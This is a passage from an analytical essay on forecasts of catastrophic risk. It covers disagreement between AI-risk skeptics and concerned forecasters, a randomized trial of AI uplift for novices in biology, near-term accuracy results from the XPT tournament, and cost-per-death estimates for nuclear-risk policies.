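The crux most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". METR is an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, this was the question that would remove the most disagreement. The table gives the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the researchers call Yael and Blake.

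| | Risk now | Chance of the finding | Risk with the finding | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

The gap between them is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to 30.3 points if METR reported these abilities and shrink to 19.2 points if it didn't. Combining their two estimates of the finding's likelihood, as VOD does, gives 22.2%, so the expected gap is

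0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The gap is one point narrower than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points. This slightly overstates the narrowing because they measure the percentage in logarithmic scores and then apply it to the gap in points.

Even the one-point narrowing depends on Yael being too pessimistic about the finding. If Yael's own figure of 31.5% is right, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as now. Under the coherence rule, Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. Blake hardly moves in either case, so the expected gap can shrink only if they disagree about how likely the finding is.

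The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if METR reported the abilities, but gave such a report only a 1% chance. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would bring them together, since they would already disagree less if they had one.

Among questions due by 2030, each group would have learned most from one about whether people on its own side changed their minds. Concerned participants expected to lower their estimates to about 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, and to raise them to about 32% otherwise. The same news would have left the median skeptic at 0.10%. Skeptics would have learned most from whether the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

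### When people move in opposite directions

Some conditions raised one person's forecast and lowered another's. One question asked participants to suppose that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would have raised their estimate of the risk, eight would have lowered it and four would have left it unchanged. Each group was split on the direction.

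Two concerned participants show how this can happen. Vincent put the risk at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI that can transform an economy can probably also destroy a civilization. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it. She reasoned that because the question excluded production by AI outside human control, growth on that scale would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. The average of their answers would reflect neither view.

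The LEAP experts agreed much more about the direction of the effect. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. Economic growth may be a worse condition to use because it can be a sign of either danger or control.

### Agreement about proportions

Groups with very different estimates of a risk can still agree on the proportion by which a set of policies would reduce it. In the nuclear survey, the specialists' baseline estimate was five times the superforecasters', but the two groups expected similar proportional cuts from the six policies together, though not from each policy alone.

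The AI project is a harder test because its baselines differed by a factor of about 200. The table gives median answers for three of the named AI policies it included.

| Policy in place by 2030 | Chance of adoption, concerned | Chance of adoption, skeptics | Risk with and without it, concerned | Risk with and without it, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9%, 21.75% | 0.09%, 0.10% |
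| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17%, 22.2% | 0.10%, 0.12% |
| US rules requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

The concerned group's estimate of the risk is 23% lower with the safety body, and the skeptics' estimate is 17% lower. That is a reduction of 5.2 percentage points for the concerned group and 0.02 for the skeptics. Although the proportional reductions are similar, a funder comparing the body with, say, a policy against pandemics could reach opposite conclusions depending on which group's estimates they used.

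For the pause, the proportions also differ, at 59% and 10%. The pattern was reversed for the testing rules, where the groups' estimates of how likely the government was to adopt them differed eightfold, but the groups agreed that adoption would not change the risk. These figures are all medians from small groups. The researchers also think most participants gave evidential forecasts, so the pause may look useful partly because it would happen only in a cautious world.

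The groups also disagree less when the deadline is further away. The median probability of a bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics. For outcomes before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450. A policy whose benefits end in 2100 would therefore miss most of the risk that skeptics foresee.

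### Whether rapid progress comes, and what follows from it

The two camps agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive but disagreed about what would happen next. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, measured this split directly, but for economic outcomes rather than catastrophes. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast economic indicators. Respondents made some forecasts with no assumption about AI and others assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated how likely that scenario was.

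The researchers then pooled the experts' forecasts and divided their total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. Suppose forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without. In this example, growth depends mostly on which scenario comes about, and the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. In the actual forecasts of economists and AI experts, the scenarios account for very little of the variance.

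| Source of the spread | Growth in 2030 | Share of adults in the labor force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert's own uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace of AI progress | 79% | 45% |
| Disagreement between experts about the outcome at a given pace | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| Each expert's own uncertainty about the pace | 5% | 3% |
| Disagreement between experts about the pace | 0.4% | 0.4% |

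Experts disagreed far more about what AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Karger and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI. But their calculation distinguishes only two paces, "rapid" and everything else, so a person who expects slow progress and a person who expects moderate progress count as agreeing about the pace and disagreeing about its effects. For growth in 2030, 10.9 of the 15.5 percentage points of disagreement come from the combined slower scenarios and only 4.6 from the rapid one. The rapid scenario does contribute more disagreement relative to its probability, which economists put at 14% on average.

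The result can't simply be applied to catastrophes. Assuming rapid progress raised the experts' typical forecast of annual growth from 2.5% to about 4%, but it raised the LEAP experts' forecast of catastrophe fivefold. If rapid progress has a larger effect on forecasts of catastrophe, disagreement about how likely it is should matter more too.

Economists' forecasts varied less with policy than with the pace of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the economic study (2026), economists considered six policies, each implemented on its own. They expected none to add more than 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2030, the effect they forecast for both a job retraining program and a "Manhattan Project" for AI with about $120 billion a year in federal spending. Universal basic income had the largest reported effect on the labor force, with an expected two-point reduction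 in participation.

### Asking the same question twice

An estimated effect means little if it changes when people answer again. The AI project tested this by accident, because participants answered two of its questions twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The METR question was nearly identical both times. The other question was about two AI disasters with large and increasing death tolls by 2030, and its wording was more rigorous the second time. The table gives the median risk of existential catastrophe in each case.

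| Question and time spent | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finding, ten minutes | 20% | 12% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| METR finding, an hour | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Two disasters, ten minutes | 37% | 23.3% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Two disasters, an hour | 17% | 23.4% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

In the quick answers, both groups' estimates of the risk were about 1.7 times as high given the METR finding. In the longer answers, the estimates were 1.1 times as high for the concerned group and ten times as high for the skeptics. The two disasters raised the concerned group's estimates in the quick answers but lowered them in the longer ones. Seven to eleven people answered each version, and not everyone answered both, so some of the change comes from who took part. Longer thought may also have improved the answers. Still,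 these changes are much larger than the 10% to 25% cuts in risk that forecasters usually expect from a single policy.

Rosenberg and colleagues also checked how much their rankings depended on which eleven people were in each group. They drew many new groups of eleven at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again each time. In the concerned group, the questions about economic growth and alignment researchers stayed near the top, but the order below them was much less stable. The skeptics' top-ranked question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws, but the order of many of the rest was mostly due to chance. A ranking of policies from a panel of this size would be about as unstable, unless one policy was far better than the others.

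### Percentages, odds and the wording of scenarios

Asking for odds instead of a percentage can change people's estimates of a small probability far more than any policy would. In the comparison mentioned earlier, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when given as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when given as odds, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The two estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, as the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out.

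The researchers changed the format and the examples at the same time, and readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results disagreed about which mattered more. One expected the examples of rare events to have the larger effect. Another argued that people see odds mostly in lotteries and percentages mostly in elections, so each format suggests a different range of probabilities.

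Answers can vary almost as much with no change in wording. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes surveys in which Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people the same question about extinction on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The medians were 1% and 0.00001%. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest available answer was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents could not have reported that a policy lowered the risk below 1%.

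All of these surveys asked the public, not specialists. If a survey's format multiplies the forecasts with and without a policy by the same factor, the relative risk stays the same, but the absolute benefit changes by that factor.

The forum post mainly criticised LEAP's scenarios. Its author argued that even the slow one, in which AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, assumed so much progress that it might pull respondents' answers upwards. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That is a reasonable defence when respondents are asked which scenario will come true, but it suggests a problem with forecasts that assume one of them. Someone told to assume slow progress may picture no further advance, while another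 respondent pictures several years of substantial gains.

### Coherence and rounding

Checks for logical consistency catch some careless answers. In the AI project, a set of answers failed if the chance of the event, multiplied by the risk given the event, exceeded the person's overall risk estimate. The researchers asked people to revise such answers and dropped the six sets out of 647 that remained inconsistent. They dropped seven more that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen.

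The 2% failure rate is only weak reassurance because the test is easy to pass. Someone who puts the catastrophe at 25% and the event at 20% can give any number from 0% to 100% for the risk given the event and still pass. The test is stricter for people who think the catastrophe is unlikely. If someone puts the catastrophe at 0.1% and the event at 5%, any answer above 2% fails.

The more overlapping answers a study collects, the more ways they can contradict each other. The economic study's decomposition calculated each person's forecast for the slower scenarios from their other answers, assuming all the answers were consistent. Karger and colleagues excluded 7% of economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, 17% of superforecasters' and 38% of the public's, presumably because many of the answers were inconsistent.

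Rounding can hide a policy's effect. If a policy cuts a 1% risk by 10%, the risk falls to 0.9%, and a forecaster who answers in whole percentages will write 1% both times. Suppose a group's true estimates are spread evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%, so that everyone reports 1%. After a 10% cut, only those who started below about 0.56% fall under 0.5% and report 0%. About 6% of the group seem to believe that the policy eliminates the risk, and the other 94% seem to believe that it does nothing. The median reported effect is zero, although everyone expects a 10% cut.

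The AI project's skeptics used finer numbers, but a fall from 0.10% to 0.09% for an international pause is only one step in the last digit. When someone who starts that low answers "no change", they may think the event is irrelevant, or that its effect is too small to be worth another decimal place. Asking directly for the percentage change would distinguish these two views.

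## What happened when the questions were answered?

Asking people the same question twice shows how unstable their estimates are, but not whether they were right. The questions about extinction are still open, but some nearer-term ones have resolved, so researchers can check the forecasters' answers to those. They can also check whether forecasters updated as their conditional forecasts implied. Someone who said the risk would be 1.5% if a certain event happened should forecast 1.5% once it happens, unless they have learned something else in the meantime. Researchers can test this even if the catastrophe itself stays unresolved for a century.

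### A laboratory trial that most forecasters misjudged

The fullest case is a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without their usual safety filters. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed three core tasks.

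In August 2025 Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The table gives the median forecasts. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
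| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, and the virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate. With groups this small, none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When the institute redrew its samples at random many times, the groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the draws.

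The trial leaves little doubt that the forecasters overrated the beginners. If 27% of people with AI could finish the core tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. If the superforecasters' 16% were right, it would be about 1 in 280.

The evidence about AI's effect is weaker. The forecasters' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The medians also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, but the largest gain consistent with the trial's results is about 7 points. AI may therefore have doubled a very small success rate, left it unchanged, or lowered it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

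The results were slightly different on the less demanding measures. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the trial's five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI found it less helpful at the end of the trial than in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

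### How the forecasters revised their estimates

Before learning the result, the forecasters also estimated the risk that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

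Chance alone probably didn't produce this. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 26 of them would have lowered their estimates only about once in 330 tries. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the trial, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, three months of other news had passed, and no comparison group answered twice without hearing the result. The size of the fall is uncertain too. The text of the institute's account puts the starting median of all 77 forecasters at 0.3%, but a footnote puts it at 0.2% in one of the charts, a difference as large as the whole reported change.

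The institute set out to record in advance how different trial results would change people's estimates of outbreak risk. It surveyed the same people afterwards, so it could in principle compare each person's predicted revision with their actual one. Its published account instead gives medians and the number of people who moved in each direction, so readers can't tell whether the 30 people who didn't change their estimates had predicted that they wouldn't.

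The account does report what forecasters expected from a future trial of the same design with newer models. If 5% of the beginners succeeded, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% of those with AI succeeded, and still only 5% of those without it, the estimate was 0.7%. It was 1.3% if half succeeded. These three points lie close to a straight line:

outbreak risk in 2028 ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate

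With the success rate entered as a percentage, the line gives risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. It would leave a risk of about 0.2% even if no beginner succeeded, which makes sense because skilled people can also cause outbreaks and laboratories can leak. This may be why so many forecasters didn't change their risk estimates. Forecasters as a group learned a lot about beginners from the result, and they cut their estimates of what beginners could do by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

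The line fits the forecasters' plain estimates less well. In the first survey, they expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, and presumably at least as many with newer models. At 27%, the line gives a risk of 0.74%, but their median estimate was 0.3%. In the second survey, they expected 7% to succeed in a 2026 repeat. At 7%, the line gives 0.34%, but their median estimate was 0.2%. By the coherence rule, either the plain estimates look too low or the conditional ones look too high. But these figures are all medians, and the gap might disappear if each person's estimates were compared separately. If it didn't, the most likely explanation would be that people give a higher figure when they picture a particular alarming result than when they estimate the risk with no result in mind.

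The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together between the two surveys. In the XPT and the later project on AI risk, months of argument had barely narrowed the disagreement. Here the participants saw both a measured result and their colleagues' forecasts, and the institute's survey can't separate the effects of the two. Both may be more persuasive than argument. These groups also disagree less about outbreak risk than about extinction caused by AI.

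The first trial's result does not settle how much AI will help in later trials. The median forecaster expected the success rate with AI to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that they were based on four successes among 77 people. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and also handled badly written questions worse. They conclude that later trials could find a larger effect. If so, the forecasters who had overestimated AI's help in the first trial may have overcorrected for the next one.

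One of the trial's co-authors, in a post for METR (2026), gives another reason for caution. A trial measures both the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it, which beginners may be slow to learn. For example, 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture. The co-author still thinks the result was useful because it surprised most of the forecasters and settled a long argument about how well beginners do without AI. A later trial that found a gain of, say, 15 percentage points would now be much easier to interpret.

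### A warning sign that had already appeared

The forecasters in the Active Site study expected too much of AI, whereas most respondents in the July 2025 biosecurity study expected too little. One of the conditions that raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test, in the first quarter of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median respondent thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030.

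OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team on the test by April 2025, according to a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. This met one of the study's thirteen conditions, and another, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met as well. In a later SecureBio evaluation, a pre-release model beat every human expert on the test. Because o3 had matched the top team before the study came out, the test could not have given officials who read the study advance warning.

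By the experts' own figures, the condition was unlikely to be met, and meeting it should have raised their estimates of the risk sharply. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if the condition is met can't have given the condition more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once it was met, they should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%.

The study's summary includes no second round of forecasts from the same people. The nearest substitute is the first Active Site survey, in which a different group answered questions about the same year, after the condition had been met.

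| | Biosecurity study | Active Site survey |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | before o3's result | August 2025 or later |
| Respondents | 46 experts, 22 generalist forecasters | 47 experts, 30 superforecasters |
| Outcome in 2028 | human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Median risk | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial result |

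The later group started at the earlier study's baseline. If the 1.5% had been a good guide to how specialists would react, the group should have started near that figure.

This test is imperfect because the two groups were different people. Superforecasters made up a slightly larger share of the second group, although the generalists in the first study had answered much as the experts did. The later study's definition of the outcome also counts outbreaks that kill few people but do enormous economic damage, so the same beliefs should produce a higher figure, which makes the gap more puzzling. Some of the later group may not have heard about o3's score. Others may have known and judged that safety filters on the public models offset much of the danger.

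The experts, told to assume that AI would match the best virologists on a test by early 2026, may also have imagined that it would be a great help in the laboratory. The Active Site trial found little sign of that in mid-2025. The co-author who wrote for METR takes the result to mean that the risk was lower than most experts had supposed from test scores alone. This can explain a fall from 0.3% to 0.2%, but not the 0.3% itself, which the forecasters gave before they saw the trial's result.

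Together with the hypothetical trials, this suggests that forecasts made in advance overstate how far one piece of news will move people. This conclusion is tentative because neither study compared the same person's predicted revision with their actual one. It matters for anyone who sets alarm thresholds by asking experts what would worry them. A government would want to respond strongly to the alarm if the experts were right in advance and slow to react later, but mildly if they exaggerated in advance and reacted sensibly later.

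### The first results of the XPT

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from the XPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the forecasts on them. These questions covered nearer-term topics such as biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and the progress of AI, and none was about a policy's effect on a catastrophe.

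AI progress surprised almost everybody. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned in 2022 to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
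| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. One surprise, the speed at which language models improved, explains much of all four outcomes, so the questions aren't independent. Together they favor the experts more strongly than any one question does, but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that four independent questions would give.

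Both groups made the opposite mistake with climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In the examples the institute published, the experts expected more of new technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

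Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or extended the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

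These results are useful for forecasting weather, prices or test scores, but they are little help with catastrophes. A no-change rule would put the chance of extinction at zero every year, and would score perfectly until an extinction occurred. It would also predict that every new policy has no effect. There is also no trend in human extinctions to extend. Using medians still makes sense, because individual errors partly cancel whatever the subject. But medians don't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as nearly everyone did about AI.

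Accuracy on these questions did not help the organizers decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. Every correlation between accuracy and estimates of the risks by 2100 was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Active Site study had a similar result. Its 15 best forecasters, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full group, and the two sets of answers overlapped heavily. After the trial, six of the 15 lowered their estimates, eight did not change them and one raised theirs, almost the same proportions as in the full group.

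Finding no correlation is weak evidence that none exists, because there were only 38 questions and many concerned rare events, which reveal little about who is accurate. If participants' accuracy scores differ little, we can't use those scores to tell whose forecasts to believe.

On the AI questions, which are closest to the subject on which the groups disagree most, the superforecasters underestimated progress by more than the experts did. They were also much less worried that AI would cause human extinction. Their misses don't show that they were wrong about extinction, because the questions concerned the speed of progress, while the two camps in the later project on AI risk disagreed mainly about what would follow from it. A forecaster who expected AI to win a mathematics medal later than it did could be right that it won't kill everyone. Faster progress should still affect estimates of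 the risk, because the LEAP experts thought a catastrophe much more likely after rapid progress. A superforecaster who agrees with them, and now thinks rapid progress more likely, has a reason to raise their estimate. Scoring the old forecasts can't show whether any superforecasters have done so.

The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover global temperatures, the cost of green hydrogen, spending on computer research and the number of international health emergencies. The institute plans to use the results to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long-term risks.

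The cruxes that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in its project on AI risk resolve by the same year, and the participants have already stated how each answer would affect their estimates. Asking the same people again soon after an answer arrives, along with some who haven't yet heard it, would provide the person-by-person comparison missing from the account of the laboratory trial.

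## Are the numbers good enough to act on?

Anyone who wants to act on these forecasts has to turn them into a price. The nuclear survey makes this possible, because Williams and colleagues asked how much each policy would cut the risk and how far a $500 million grant to a nonprofit would raise its chance of adoption. For the crisis communications network, the median specialist's answers imply that the grant would lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe by

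(25% − 15%) × 25% × 5% = 0.125 percentage points

The median superforecaster's answers give

(18% − 10%) × 15% × 1% = 0.012 percentage points

The survey defines a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the grant would avert 12,500 deaths in expectation on the specialists' figures, at a cost of $40,000 per death averted. On the superforecasters' figures, it would avert 1,200, at about $417,000 each.

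### What the grant calculation assumes

Williams and colleagues advise against estimating cost-effectiveness from their results. Such estimates are unreliable because they multiply medians from separate questions. If we instead use the median of participants' own absolute reductions, the price rises to about $59,000 for the specialists' median (0.85 percentage points) and $625,000 for the superforecasters' (0.1 percentage points).

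The baseline has the opposite effect, because the 5% and 1% already include some chance that governments build the network anyway. Measured against a world without the network, the prices fall to about $34,000 and $375,000.

The calculation also treats the 25% as an effect of the network itself. If the specialists' forecasts partly reflect the better relations that would lead nine governments to join a network, the grant would buy less than the figure suggests. Even a purely causal estimate may not apply to the grant, because governments might leave a network unused more often if a well-funded nonprofit talked them into it than if they had wanted it themselves. On the other hand, 10 million deaths is the minimum for a catastrophe, and a war that killed 100 million would make every price ten times lower. The calculation leaves out what governments would spend on building the network and any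 benefits after 2045.

Apart from the death toll, the quantified adjustments change each price by no more than about half, so the tenfold gap between the groups remains. Forecasters within each group disagree even more. The middle half of specialists expected the network to reduce risk by between 0.02 and 4.4 percentage points. If the grant raises the chance of adoption by ten percentage points, the price per death averted is $2.5 million at the low estimate and about $11,000 at the high one.

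Opinions are so far apart that the choice between mean and median matters. A funder who gives every specialist equal weight should use the mean reduction, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. Averaging just the median and the two ends of that middle range gives 1.76 points, twice the median, and a price of about $28,000. The median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but it also ignores how much worse things would be if the worried specialists were right.

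### What survives the tenfold gap

The same multiplication works for all six policies. The last column gives participants' own ranking of the policies for the $500 million, which was the same in both groups.

| Policy | Price per expected death averted, specialists | The same, superforecasters | Rank for funding, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | $40,000 | $417,000 | 1 |
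| Failsafe reviews | $33,000 | $1.7 million | 2 |
| Moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command | $50,000 | $2.4 million | 3 |
| Test-ban treaty ratified | $286,000 | $5 million | 4 |
| Treaty ending production of weapons material | $741,000 | $4.2 million | 5 |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | $100,000 | $16.7 million | 6 |

The same three policies rank highest under both sets of prices. The groups disagree about the rest, with prices that differ by about sixfold for the weapons-material treaty and by more than 160-fold for the president's sole authority. The order within the top three is also fragile. Based on the specialists' medians, the failsafe reviews are slightly cheaper than the network. But the typical specialist thought the grant would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.5 for the reviews and 1.4 for the network, and using those multipliers instead of the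 change in medians makes the two policies' prices exactly equal.

So a foundation that had already decided to spend $500 million on nuclear risk could use the survey to draw up a shortlist. A foundation choosing between nuclear risk and something else needs to know the cost per death averted. If it would pay up to $1 million to avert a death, it should fund the network on either group's figures, but if its limit is $100,000, it should do so only if it believes the specialists.

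Agreement on the order is still only agreement. Two teams ranked COVID-19 policies alike in 2020 and both underestimated the epidemic.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Picking the policy with the largest estimated benefit adds an error of its own. Suppose three policies each truly cut a risk by 10%, and each estimate is equally likely to come out five points too high or five points too low. All three estimates will be too low only one time in eight. The other seven times, at least one policy shows a 15% cut. On average the highest estimate is

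7/8 × 15% + 1/8 × 5% = 13.75%

Someone who picks the policy with the highest estimate should expect it to deliver about a quarter less than estimated, even though each estimate is right on average. With six policies, the highest estimate averages 14.8%.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It weakens when the options' true effects differ more. If one policy cut the risk by 25% and the others by 10%, errors of five points could never change which policy looked best, and its estimate would be right on average. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* replaced some faulty simulation results in their original paper, but the expected disappointment was still smaller when the true values were further apart.

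The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average of the whole list, moving the noisier ones further. If half of the variation among the specialists' six estimates were noise, the network's 25% cut would shrink to about 20%, and the price per death would rise from $40,000 to about $49,000. The order of the estimates stays the same if they are all equally noisy, but it can change if some are noisier than others. Small groups judged 17 of the survey's 23 policies, those that concerned particular rivalries. Ten specialists estimated a 25% cut for a dialogue between China and the United States, the same as 96 specialists estimated for the network. The sampling error of the dialogue's estimate is about three times as large, so that estimate should be moved further towards the average.

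A panel can also avoid the problem by having one half choose the policy and the other half estimate its benefit. Abaluck takes a similar precaution when he compares AI forecasters with people, choosing each round's "best" model by its scores in earlier rounds. Neither remedy corrects a mistake that everyone on the panel shares.

### The case against using the probabilities at all

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on such forecasts, at least for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it, but governments have to justify what they do to the people they restrict. A rule against releasing AI models openly, for example, burdens some companies and users, who can fairly ask where the number behind the rule came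 from. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify that number in only three ways, and none of them works for AI extinction.

Past experience can sometimes justify a forecast. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

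A theory that everyone accepts could also justify the numbers. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but they can estimate how often one should happen because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to frequency. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

Only the forecaster's own judgment remains, and a good record may not be enough reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success on ordinary questions can hide enormous errors on rare ones. They imagine two forecasters judging events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. An organizer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that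 the first would score better under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule.

Those numbers are so large partly because the difference shows up on only one question in a hundred. If every question concerned an event with a 0.1% chance, the roughly 330 questions calculated earlier would be enough under the logarithmic rule. But forecasters don't have that many unrelated catastrophes to practice on, so the conclusion holds even if the figures exaggerate it.

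They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring is their other reason for suspicion. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.37%, even though their "true belief" might seem closer to 0.1%. The scoring argument is weak, because the mean is the right number for calculating expected deaths. The argument about who volunteers is stronger, and applies to any panel recruited from people who already work on a danger.

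### What the defenders say

The standard reply is that governments rely on probabilities whether or not they state them. Karger made this argument about congressional hearings, and he compared extinction forecasts to economists' surveys of expected inflation, which have run since the 1960s. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, he said the experts and superforecasters in the XPT might both be wrong, but anyone who disagrees with them can now say by how much.

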